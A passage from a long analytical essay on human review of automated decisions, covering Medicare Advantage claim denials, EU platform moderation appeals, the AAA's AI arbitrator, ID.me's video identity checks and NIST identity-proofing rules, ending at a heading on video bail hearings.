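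Official figures for 2024 come from two sources. Insurers' reports to the government, which KFF analysed, cover every kind of service for the whole year. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined nursing facility requests from June 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The 19 insurers it studied cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

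| | All services, 2024 | Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | Of these, handled by naviHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests denied | 7.7% | 12% | 14% |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 18% | not given |
| Share of appeals in which the insurer changed its decision | 80.7% | 95% | 97% |

At the June 2024 rates, insurers deny 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appeal about 22 of those denials, and the insurers reverse about 21. The reversals show that at least 17% of the denials were wrong. If the 98 uncontested denials were also wrong, the share would be 99%. The figures can't narrow that range much because people choose whether to appeal.

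A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the patient. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. The insurers themselves reversed these decisions, presumably in most cases after someone read a fuller file. That suggests many of the errors came from missing records or a hasty first review, and that a second remote reviewer could correct them.

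The 97% for naviHealth doesn't measure nH Predict's accuracy either. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's sample. The figures also leave out people who lost coverage mid-stay, as Kell and Lokken did. These patients can appeal to a QIO, which may be less generous than an insurer reconsidering its own refusal. Livanta, another QIO, rejected all three of Clemens's appeals, according to the complaint. But lawyers chose these plaintiffs because they had lost, so their cases are weak evidence of the usual result.

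The inspector general found that insurers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Reviewers may have assumed that the home could provide the care, which might be true of some homes but not others. The inspector general recommended that Medicare find out why the rates differed.

Even a quick reversal can come too late to prevent a delay in care. In November 2023, UnitedHealth denied Darlene Buckner coverage for a nursing facility just after her triple bypass surgery. A hospital caseworker appealed the next day, and UnitedHealth reversed the denial two days after that. But the hospital had already discharged her, so she needed a new referral and did not reach the facility until 21 November. She was back in hospital on the 29th. The plaintiffs blame the delay for her deterioration, and UnitedHealth says it doesn't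 know whether the delay caused it.

### Cigna's PxDx

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case say that doctors had too little influence over the result, while the complaint about Cigna, another large insurer, is that its doctors spent too little time on claims. According to CBS News, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit allege that the doctors could reject claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

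At the alleged speed of one second per denial, one doctor could sign all 300,000 denials in 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Nobody can open a patient's file in a second, so if the allegation is true, the decisions were automated and doctors only signed them. It would have made no difference whether the doctors worked remotely or at the patient's bedside.

Georgetown Law's list of lawsuits, *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices*, identifies the case as *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court in California. Cigna was still fighting the case when the newsletter covered it, some time after June 2026. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a separate class action over nH Predict.

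### Rules that require a clinician

Federal rules already forbid Medicare Advantage plans from relying on an algorithm instead of the patient's own circumstances when they decide whether care is medically necessary, according to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*. They also require a physician or similar professional to review any denial on those grounds. As Tunheim quoted the regulation, the insurer must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A reviewer can read all of these remotely and weigh the physician's written recommendations without speaking to the physician.

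The government has adopted the same principle for its own pilot of AI in traditional Medicare, which began in six states in January 2026. Licensed clinicians must make every recommendation not to pay (Mondaq, *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued for records of how the pilot works and alleges that the pilot denies too many requests.

A growing number of states have passed laws pressing insurers to show that AI tools support human judgment about medical necessity rather than replace it, Mondaq reports. California's SB 1120 and Arizona's HB 2175 (2026) are among the laws that require a clinician to decide. If a law specifies only who must decide, a doctor can comply without examining the patient or calling the treating doctor. The state laws also may not help people in Kell's position. Tunheim dismissed claims under Oregon, Minnesota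 and California statutes that required companies to assess insurance claims individually and by reasonable standards, because federal rules already govern how Medicare Advantage plans decide. Under that reasoning, a state law about who may refuse care would probably bind only other kinds of health insurance, though another court might leave the states more room.

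## Review on paper alone: platform moderation appeals and AI-drafted arbitration awards

Unlike the doctors in the Medicare cases, who could have telephoned the ward, a reviewer handling a social media user's appeal over a deleted post or suspended account normally deals with the user only in writing. Since late 2025, American construction firms have also been able to settle disputes over money in writing, with software drafting the decision and a human arbitrator reviewing it.

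### Complaining to the platform: Article 20

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. Article 20 lets them complain to the platform itself within six months. They can complain about a deleted post, a suspended account or the platform's refusal to take down somebody else's post. The platform may use software to handle the complaint but may not decide it by software alone.

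A human may not look at a case until someone complains. According to Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, automated systems now decide essentially every item they cover unless the law requires a human, and people mostly measure how well the software performs. All three work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is roughly 226,000 complaints a day. Spending one minute on each would take some 470 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year, and spending ten minutes would take about 4,700. Large companies could afford either, so the volume doesn't prove that human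 review is a formality. But an employee with one minute per complaint may add very little to the software's decision, as the Uber drivers suspected of the team in Kraków.

The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a parliamentary question the Commission received in January 2026, asks how the Commission enforces the ban on purely automated complaint decisions. It cites tests by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure at all, which makes a right to human review hard to use.

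### Taking the dispute outside: Article 21

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The service is normally free to the user because the platform pays, and the body should decide within 90 days. The platform must engage with the body's decisions in good faith but doesn't have to follow them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that regulators in eight countries have certified nine such bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin.

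Appeals Centre Europe, another body, runs a typical file-only review. The user fills in a short form. Staff check that the dispute falls within the Centre's remit and ask the platform for the post. A reviewer then compares the post with the platform's policy, including any exceptions, and considers human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default.

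Review on paper works well when the post contains everything that matters. In two such cases, meeting the user would probably have added nothing. In the first, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the model's nipples, as Meta's rules require, and the reviewer could see that on a screen. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. In the other, TikTok had suspended a Dutch user over a post that praised throwing a brick into somebody's apartment. The Centre read the post and agreed with TikTok.

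The two bodies' figures look similar at first. The first column comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), and the second from Eder and colleagues.

| | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | more than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Disputes within the body's remit | about 12,400 (just over half) | about 4,470 (51%) |
| Decisions against the platform, counting defaults | 88% | 84.4% |
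| Decisions against the platform where the body reviewed the substance | 59% | 72.1% |
| Decisions made without the necessary material from the platform | 72% of all decisions | 66% of decisions on restricted content |

The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. The Commission reports a lower reversal rate for all such bodies in the first half of 2025. They reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in that period and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Different treatment of defaults may explain part of the gap.

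The 59% depends partly on who complained. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes in which the Centre saw the content. They presumably picked posts they thought clearly broke the rules, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. A remote reviewer who reads Slovak well would catch such posts.

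### Suspended accounts and missing files

Account suspensions are the Centre's largest category, with 44% of eligible disputes, and the one where its reviews work worst. The Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but the platform usually can't or won't send it. Some platforms say they can't find the post, and others send only the user's profile biography. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 (about 2%) of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

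The user then wins by default, but the decision is only procedural and the platform doesn't have to reopen the account. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears from frustrated users every week. When it did see the content, it overturned only about 35% of suspensions, so many of the people who won by default would probably have lost a proper review. Others have lost an income, as the Uber drivers did, and still don't know which post caused it.

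Other bodies have had similar trouble. The Austrian regulator's service received 1,004 applications about more than 30 platforms in 2025, according to RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025 außergerichtliche Streitbeilegungsstelle*. Eder and colleagues report that the service blamed platforms' complicated sign-up procedures for hampering cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. They think platforms often struggle to trace a decision through their own systems, so some files may be missing because of poor records rather than reluctance.

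Platforms also differ in how often they carry out the decisions. User Rights found that TikTok handled the content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only around 13%. These figures include cases in which User Rights had agreed with the platform. The rates at which complainants ended up with what they wanted were 69% for TikTok and below 7% for Meta.

Neither a platform's own employees nor outside reviewers reliably provide a meaningful review. Employees can see the whole account and change the result, but they may have very little time. Outside reviewers have weeks, but they can't force anyone to act and may not have the file.

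Asking the platform to reconsider is a simpler remedy that doesn't depend on the quality of the outside reviewer. User Rights does this at the start, when it sends the platform the user's explanation. Platforms reversed their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

### What a reversal reveals about the other removals

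Agarwal and colleagues ask what a platform can learn from successful appeals when the people who appeal are not a random sample. They conclude that appeals are a poor way to estimate the number of mistakes but a good way to establish a minimum. Their work is theoretical and uses no data from Meta or anyone else.

Suppose a platform automatically removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 8,000 of those, a reversal rate of 40%. As with the Medicare denials, that rate is weak evidence of how many of the 980,000 unappealed removals were mistakes. The number could be zero or hundreds of thousands.

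The platform knows that at least 8,000 removals, or 0.8% of the total, were wrong, because it conceded those errors. The true error rate can't be lower than this, since removals that nobody appealed can only add to the number of mistakes. For the same reason, the platform doesn't need to wait for every appeal to arrive. A minimum of 0.5% in the second month is already valid.

The result rests on three main assumptions:

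- Each reversal belongs to one of the 1,000,000 removals, and the platform counts it once. If it mixes in reversals of last year's removals, the floor may be too high.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence, used the same version of the policy and applied the same standard. If the user sends new evidence, or the platform restores the post out of goodwill, the reversal doesn't show that the original removal was wrong.
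- The reviewer was right to reverse. "Right" here means consistent with the platform's own rules, however good or bad those rules are.

The last two rarely hold perfectly, so the paper adds a correction. If R is the number of reversals, ε the share that are not genuine concessions, and F the number of wrong removals, then F ≥ (1 − ε)R. If a tenth of the 8,000 reversals were goodwill gestures, the floor would fall to 7,200, or 0.72%.

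The platform can compare the floor with a target. If it promised in advance that no more than 0.5% of these removals would be wrong, which allows 5,000 mistakes, it has missed the target unless more than 37.5% of its reversals were not genuine. If it promised 1%, the floor of 0.8% does not show whether it met the target. The authors want platforms to report such a result as "no contradiction detected", because the true error rate could still be 1% or 30%.

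The floor can also be low because the reviewers are bad. A reviewer trained on the same misreading of a policy as the software will uphold its wrong removals, and a platform that grants fewer appeals will look better without correcting anything. In the example, a stricter reviewer who reversed only 2,000 removals would lower the floor to 0.2%.

The paper says that only checking a random sample of removals can provide evidence about those that nobody appealed, but it warns against using reversals to test the sample's result. If the sample suggests that at most 2% of removals are wrong, but reversals alone come to 3%, then one of the two sets of records must be faulty, or they cover different removals. The comparison can reveal that problem, but not whether moderation is getting worse. If it were, the error rate in an accurate sample would rise along with the reversals, and the two would remain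 consistent.

EU law doesn't yet enable outsiders to make the comparison with a target. Platforms must publish indicators of their software's accuracy and explain how they calculated them, but the DSA doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to set a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of removals it did not reverse. By that measure, the platform in the example would be 99.2% accurate, and the one with the stricter reviewer 99.8%.

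The second assumption is also the reason not to read too much into the default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe. Nobody looked at the evidence in those 7,378 cases, so they don't show that any decision was mistaken. The almost 50 million reversals that the Commission counted can't be used as a minimum for the error rate either, until somebody matches them with the decisions they reversed.

### An AI draft and a human signature

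In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a neutral person decide it privately instead of going to court, and the decision is usually binding. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run arbitrations since 1926, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes with two parties and no live testimony (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA and the consultancy McKinsey trained the software on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*.

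Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every award. The AAA sets out the procedure in its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, and in an online guide, *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The claimant files a brief description of the dispute and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case can go to a conventional AAA arbitration if the parties' contract provides for one.
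2. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn.
3. The software summarises the claims, the exhibits and the case as a whole. The parties correct the summaries or comment on them.
4. The software picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and either party can object.
5. The software lists the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the list. The software then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
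6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of it, then signs it.

The rules do not provide for a hearing. The arbitrator may consider only the parties' submissions and, after the award, may correct only clerical and arithmetical mistakes.

This gives the parties more influence over the file than Uber's drivers or most social media users have. If the software overlooks an invoice or garbles an argument, the party relying on it is likely to notice. Quinn Emanuel, a litigation firm, suggests in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the process may be more transparent than ordinary AAA arbitration. But the parties never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so if it misreads a contract clause at that stage, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the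 AAA published before the launch, makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies.

The arbitrator has little time for the review, since the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. At $400 an hour, the whole fee would pay for a little over six hours of the arbitrator's time, before the AAA takes its share. That could be plenty for a dispute over one unpaid invoice, but it would be tight for a few hundred pages of site correspondence, and the arbitrator would be tempted to rely on the summaries. Automation bias is also a risk, because the arbitrator starts from a finished draft.

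Courts may eventually have to decide how much drafting an arbitrator can delegate. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first case in which a party seeks a ruling on whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role. The AAA's rules reduce the risk of such a challenge for its own system because both sides consent in advance to the software's preliminary decision.

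### Consent and early results

The AI arbitrator seems to have had fewer cases because both parties must agree to use it, either beforehand or once they are in dispute, when they often disagree about procedure too. Quinn Emanuel reported that it had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly for this reason. The AAA launched its Resolution Simulator the same month, announcing it on 4 March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It lets one party submit its side of a construction dispute and get a non-binding simulated decision. The simulator should be easier to try, but its forecast may be too optimistic without the other side's documents.

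The association has since opened the AI arbitrator to documents-only commercial cases. It expects to move eventually into higher-value, more complex areas such as consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government.

The American Arbitration Association now advertises "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. It published the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they can't have come originally from finished cases. It has also said that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a much bigger improvement than 25%. Under the rules, a case takes at least nine weeks if the parties use every deadline, even without a counterclaim, so the shorter time presumably depends on their filing early. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right. That would be fairly easy to test, for instance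 by giving the same closed files to some arbitrators with the AI draft and to others without it.

### When the file is enough

The two systems differ in ways that affect how much a reviewer can do from the file:

| | Platform appeals under the DSA | The AAA's AI arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually one post, sometimes an account that earns somebody a living | Money, so far mostly in small business disputes |
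| Consent | The user chooses to complain, and the platform has to take part | Both sides must agree |
| Who supplies the file | Mostly the platform | Both sides |
| Is anyone's truthfulness at issue? | Rarely for a post, often when a user says that somebody else controlled the account | The AAA excludes live witnesses, but the documents may still conflict |
| Effect of the review | The platform can reverse itself, but an outside body can only recommend | Binding, unless the parties chose an advisory award |

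Whether a file is enough for review depends on more than the stakes. A construction firm may have far more money at risk than a photographer with one deleted picture, but the file can be enough in both cases because the dispute is about what a document or image contains and how a rule applies to it. The owner of a suspended account may have more at stake than either of them, but the reviewer often has nothing to read.

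Consent makes up for some of the weaknesses of a file-only review. Two companies with lawyers can judge whether their dispute will suffer without a hearing, and either can refuse if it expects to need a witness. That protection may weaken if the AAA moves into consumer and employment cases, because a worker who accepted the process in a standard contract years earlier hasn't really made the same choice. Social media users can get a hearing only by going to court.

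Many files that look inadequate only need another document. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026; two of the three work at Amazon) studies appeals by sellers on a large online marketplace, where a second reviewer checks the first reviewer's rejections. The second reviewer often reversed a rejection by doing something the first had skipped, such as checking an invoice with the supplier or comparing it with transaction records, rather than by reasoning better from the same papers.

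The researchers built this into software that predicts the second reviewer's decision. A language model working from the file alone matched the human experts in 70.8% of cases. The match rose to 87.5% when the model had to tie each conclusion to a specific check and could ask for more information instead of guessing, and to 95.8% when it could also draw on similar past cases. The first increase suggests that many of the mismatches came from forcing a decision on an incomplete file, though agreeing with a reviewer isn't the same as being right. The AAA's rules give the arbitrator no comparable way to ask for more, since the parties decide what goes into the file and the arbitrator may not look beyond it.

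Review on paper is harder when no further document exists. The Hungarian dispute body rejected complaints from people whose accounts a platform had suspended after a hack, on the grounds that there was no separate decision to challenge, and Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes over hacked accounts or impersonation. In such a case the file contains the offending post, and everyone may agree that it broke the rules, but the user says a stranger wrote it. Login records might settle that, but only the platform has them, and if they are inconclusive the reviewer has to decide whether to believe the user.

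A construction dispute can raise the same kind of problem. Suppose a builder claims payment for extra work that the owner approved in a conversation on site, and the owner denies the conversation. An arbitrator can look for an email the next day, a delivery note or a change in the invoices. If there is nothing, the file contains only two contradictory written statements. The software can summarise both accurately, but the summaries won't settle whether the conversation took place. The builder would probably then prefer a hearing, but under the American Arbitration Association's rules one party can't take the case out of the process alone. The owner would have to agree, or the AAA would have to decide that the case no longer fits.

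## Video calls that replace an in-person identity check

Checking someone's identity should be easier than checking whether an unrecorded conversation took place, because a reviewer can compare a face with an identity document. During the pandemic, more than 20 US states used a private company, ID.me, to make that comparison, first with software and then, if the software failed, by video call.

### From selfie to video call

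Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* (2021) describes the case of Lucy (not her real name), a grocery delivery worker and mother of two in Houston who applied for unemployment benefits in January 2021. ID.me had her photograph herself and her driving licence, and its software found that the faces didn't match. Texas denied her claim on 9 February. She appealed on the state's website and kept ringing its helpline, but the line would cut her off after two hours on hold, and by March she couldn't afford her rent.

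ID.me (2022) described its process in an April letter to two committees of the US House of Representatives that were investigating it. Its software compares a selfie with the photo on the identity document, and the company also looks for the person in financial and telephone records. Between 85% and 90% of users finish this in minutes. The other 10–15% go to a video call with an employee the company calls a Trusted Referee. These users upload their documents and then show them to the referee on camera.

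Failed face recognition probably accounts for only some of those 10–15%, although the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis attributed all of them to it in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). The calls also served people with no credit history, people who had recently changed their name and soldiers abroad, any of whom might look like their photo. In New York the share was 25%, or just over 180,000 people, according to a state comptroller's report cited in New York Focus' *New York’s Chosen AI Keeps Users From Collecting Unemployment*.

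Nobody seems to know how often the face match itself failed. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, said it was about 99.9% effective in VICE's *Facial recognition failures are locking people out of unemployment systems*. A year later, ID.me (2022) told the House committees that it had no general data on the error rates of the software, which it bought from other companies. It had run two analyses and found no statistically significant link between skin tone and failing the automated process.

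The error rate depends heavily on the software. *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (Hantz, 2023), a report from the US Labor Department's inspector general, cites 2019 tests in which some algorithms failed to match two photos of the same person less than 0.5% of the time and others more than 10%. In later tests, poor photographs, including underexposed pictures of people with dark skin, accounted for much of the difference in error rates between demographic groups. A video call on the same phone in the same dim light has the same problem, but a referee can ask the caller to move to a window.

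ID.me told the committees that it never refused anyone only because a selfie didn't match, and that it refused people only after a referee couldn't confirm their documents. But ID.me only confirmed identities. The states decided who got paid, and Texas denied Lucy's claim after the automated check. Hantz found that states offered people who couldn't complete the check alternatives such as paper forms or an office visit, but that some denied the claim and left the person to dispute it.

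Tim Weaver, a gig worker in Las Vegas, was locked out after ID.me's software rejected his selfie three times without giving a reason. Nevada's staff sent him back to ID.me, whose support chat didn't help. He told VICE that the company contacted him only after he criticised it on Twitter, and by the time it verified him he had gone three weeks without benefits.

### How long people waited

The House investigators obtained ID.me's own records of the time between a user uploading the last document and reaching a referee. These are some of the monthly averages, in minutes, from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Average Wait Time (in Minutes) for Users Entering ID.me’s Supervised Remote Pathway*:

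| State | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 575 | 3 | 89 |
| Nevada | 285 | 5 | 116 |
| Texas | 253 | 3 | 99 |
| New Jersey | 6 | 3 | 95 |
| Mississippi | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In April 2021 the average wait was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states with figures. The records cover only people who eventually reached a referee, so they leave out anyone who gave up waiting or, like Weaver, was locked out before getting that far.

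A long queue is harder on people who borrow a device or use a library computer. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021, and 23% had no desktop or laptop. Appointments would have helped people without their own device, but ID.me had removed the option because it was "hindering efficiency".

New Jersey also offered in-person verification through another company, and the committees thought the state's short wait showed the value of this option. The figures are weak support for that, because Mississippi's wait was even shorter and New Jersey's was about as long as Texas's in January 2022, although by then ID.me itself was arranging in-person checks for people the state invited. A better argument for an office is that people without a suitable phone can use it.

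The committees also accused ID.me of playing down the problem to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. At a meeting in April 2021, the company said its wait was "about 2 hours as of today", well below the monthly averages, though the wait on a single day could differ from the average. ID.me said it regretted the long waits, according to The Independent's *IRS contractor gets more scrutiny in congressional report*. It had also told the committees that it meant its service to supplement the states' own offices and call centres, many of which had closed or were overwhelmed.

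### The referees' work

ID.me hired nearly 1,500 people in the first two years of the pandemic, most of them for customer service. In Business Insider's *Inside ID.me's torrid pandemic growth spurt*, former employees said that most of the hires were recent graduates earning $20 an hour or less, and that some of their trainers had worked there for under three months. They said a video agent was expected to verify about 40 people a day. That allows around 12 minutes per caller in an eight-hour shift, which seems enough to compare a face with a licence but not to help a victim of identity theft. Managers ranked staff by how many people or documents they had verified. A spokesperson disputed much of this account, saying that speed and accuracy counted equally and that a separate team helped victims of identity theft.

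ID.me's government clients paid it only for users it verified, and the company argued that this aligned its interests with theirs. This payment model gave ID.me a reason to help honest claimants, which Uber's risk team and naviHealth's medical directors arguably lacked, but it also made approving an impostor more profitable than turning one away. The company's spokesperson told Business Insider that in doubtful cases "we bias towards access".

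These inquiries established how long people waited, but not how often the referees were right. ID.me told New York Focus that it had studied cases in which its staff wrongly identified fraud, but did not share how often this happened. The US Government Accountability Office's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) found that the IRS, which paid for ID.me's service from 2021, had set no measurable goals for the checks and relied on ID.me's assessments of its own performance. One of the company's measures, the "true pass rate", left out everyone who abandoned the process.

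The hardest cases to interpret are people who abandon the check. In July 2020 Florida offered about 52,000 claimants flagged by its fraud software a chance to prove their identity through ID.me. Only 26% tried, and 86% of those succeeded, which cleared about 11,600 people. The 38,000 or so who never tried may have been mostly criminals using stolen names, or they may have included many people who missed the message or had no working camera. As with the Medicare denials that nobody appealed, the records don't show which.

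### When NIST counts a remote check as in person

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, sets three levels of confidence for identity checks. ID.me works at the middle level, which allows checks from home. The top level normally required the applicant to appear in person, but the third revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* accepted a remote session as equivalent if it met seven conditions. NIST explained the reasons for most of them in *A.8 Supervised Remote Identity Proofing*.

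| Condition in the third revision | Purpose | Could a video call to somebody's home meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider monitors the whole session, and the applicant doesn't leave | Someone who steps away could return in disguise or send in another person | Yes |
| A live operator takes part throughout | The operator can react to what happens | Yes |
| The operator can clearly see everything the applicant does | NIST wanted the face, hands and upper body in view, which may take several cameras | Rarely, with one phone |
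| Built-in scanners and sensors do any digital checks of documents, such as reading a passport chip | Nobody can easily swap or alter the equipment | No, the equipment belongs to the applicant |
| Operators have training in spotting fraud and running a session | Forgeries are easy to miss | Yes |
| The equipment resists and detects tampering | A kiosk in a shopping centre needs more protection than one in a guarded room | No |
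| The station and the server prove their identity to each other and encrypt the connection | Neither end can be an impostor | Not in the same way, because the provider doesn't control the phone |

NIST reserved the term "Supervised Remote" for sessions at a station that the provider controls, often with an attendant beside it, and with an operator somewhere else. During the pandemic, the station and the operator could be in different rooms of the same building to avoid infection. ID.me also called its video calls "Supervised Remote", but a call to a user's own phone didn't meet NIST's definition, even with a trained employee watching. NIST's *A.10 IAL2 Remote Identity Proofing* points out that the opposite term, "unsupervised", didn't necessarily mean that nobody was there.

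The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) replaced these confusing names. A video call on the applicant's own device is now "remote attended", and a session at a location and on equipment the provider controls is "on-site attended". Only on-site attended sessions are acceptable at the top level. The applicant must be there for the whole process, which includes checking the documents, comparing the applicant's face with the document, and collecting at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint. The official can still appear on a screen from elsewhere.

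NIST still requires the whole session to be monitored by high-resolution video, according to the rules as quoted by Trust Swiftly, a company that sells identity checks. It slightly relaxed the live operator's role, requiring the operator to take part while the provider collects, validates and verifies the evidence rather than for the entire session. At the top level, one very strong document can now be enough, whereas the third revision required at least two documents.

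Of the three distances between a reviewer and a case, NIST cares most about the distance to the physical evidence. It lets the official sit hundreds of miles from the applicant as long as the provider controls the camera, the scanner and the room. HMRC's reviewers had no comparable control over the evidence, since they judged whatever scans and letters the parents posted.

NIST also redefined the "trusted referee". The third revision's examples were mostly people who could vouch for the applicant, such as a notary, a guardian or a doctor. The fourth uses the term for trained staff who decide difficult cases, much as ID.me did, and calls the person who vouches an "applicant reference". An applicant reference could help a homeless person who has no suitable papers but whose social worker knows them well.

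In the third revision, NIST advised providers not to tell applicants exactly which check they had failed, because a criminal could learn from the answer. This may be why Weaver never got a reason. It also leaves honest applicants unsure whether to find better light, renew a licence or correct a name. A live referee can partly solve this by asking for another document without revealing what went wrong.

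### Faked and injected video

Someone can fool a video check by holding a photo, a mask or another screen up to the camera. In its third revision, NIST told operators at the top level to look for unnatural materials on the face or fingers. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds prepared or computer-generated video straight into the call. This is harder to spot because the referee never sees the real room. A provider that controls the camera can largely prevent injection, but a provider calling the applicant's own phone has to rely on software that looks for signs of a fake.

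Impostors have already used fake video on live calls. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with faked colleagues. The employee had presumably seen some of the real people before, whereas a referee is meeting a stranger.

People are poor at recognising deepfakes. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 56 papers and found that participants judged video correctly 57% of the time, not reliably better than guessing. Suppose 1,000 people call, ten of them impostors with faked faces, and a referee is right 57% of the time about both groups. The referee would catch about six impostors and wrongly suspect more than 420 honest callers. A real referee would probably trust most callers, and so would wrongly suspect fewer honest ones but let in more impostors.

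Most deepfake detection experiments use recorded clips, so they may understate what a referee can do live. Asking the caller to turn sideways or pass a hand across their face can disrupt a crude fake, but this probably won't work on good fakes for much longer. Detection software can also help, though it carries the usual risk of automation bias. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh et al., 2022) found that people judged videos more accurately when they saw a detection program's prediction, but often did worse when the prediction was wrong. Fakes have improved a great deal since then.

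Stronger checks for faked video would probably cause the most trouble for people with old phones and slow connections, because their genuine video freezes and blurs. Many of them were in ID.me's queue because their selfies had failed.

### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule about acting on a face match. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can set this rule aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most damage.

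The rule wouldn't have helped Lucy, even in Europe. It covers systems that identify people by searching a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. The Act excludes software that only confirms that people are who they say they are. The rule also governs what happens after the software finds a match, and the software didn't find one for Lucy.

ID.me ran a search of this general kind, called Duplicate Face Detection, which compared each new selfie with those of existing users to catch people claiming under several names. It flagged about eight users in 10,000 for human review. Former employees told Business Insider that the system often showed them faces that clearly belonged to different people. Article 14(5) might still not cover this search, because the users took the selfies themselves. But a false match makes an honest person look like a fraudster, and in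 the 2019 tests, searches of a whole database produced more false matches for African American women.

The word "separately" matters because two employees who look at the same pair of photos together, or one after the other with the first answer on the screen, can easily make the same mistake. A two-person rule alone didn't convince the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in Uber's case. Article 14(5) doesn't require either employee to meet or speak to the person being identified. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

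## Bail and deportation hearings by video

Unlike people who call ID.me from home, somebody in a police cell or an immigration detention centre can't move to a window for better light or fetch another document from the next room. Courts have held hearings by video for people in custody for decades, mostly to avoid transporting them, and researchers can use court records to compare these cases with cases heard in person.

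A video link could harm the person on the screen by changing how the judge sees the case, perhaps because a bad picture makes an honest person look evasive. Even if the judge is as fair as ever, the link could also reduce the person's participation, so that they ask fewer questions, don't find a lawyer or never make a claim that might have succeeded. A better camera might improve the judge's view, but it wouldn't help people with tasks such as filling in an asylum application.

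### Cook County's television bail hearings

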